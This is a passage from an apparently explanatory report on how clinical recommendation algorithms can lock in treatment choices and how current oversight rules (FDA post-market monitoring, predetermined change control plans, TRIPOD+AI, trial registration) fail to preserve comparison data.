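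Making no recommendation when the evidence is uncertain would have prevented the lock-in described earlier, in which 3 of the first 20 patients on B died and the system abandoned the drug. The 95% confidence interval for mortality on B runs from 3% to 38%, which includes the 10% on A. Without a recommendation, about 150 of the subgroup's 500 patients would have stayed on B each year. The doctors' choices might still be confounded, and patients would lose the benefit of advice that was uncertain but correct. The developer would also have to admit uncertainty, which may be unattractive if customers prefer a product that always gives an answer.

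### Official rules

Current oversight deals mainly with the model. Fosset and colleagues, writing in August 2026, report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects continuous local monitoring after a product reaches the market and lets developers set out certain future updates in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". As they describe them, neither measure requires a hospital or vendor to keep alternative treatments in use or report how many similar patients receive each one.

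A developer could comply with both even as treatment B disappeared from the records. Monitoring alone has no comparison group, so Fosset and colleagues propose rules for when a warning from monitoring should lead to a formal trial. One such warning could be a fall in the share of similar patients who receive B, and regulators could ask for that share without requiring randomization.

Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might alter its later performance.

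Existing rules can also discourage deliberate variation. Clinical trials normally have a fixed protocol, but a permanent floor on each option's probability in a commercial product would resemble a trial with no end date. Researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register a trial in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. The Oralytics team therefore specified beforehand how its algorithm would learn and what it would do if something failed. When the software could not build a new schedule of prompts, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5, so the data from these failures could still be used for comparisons.
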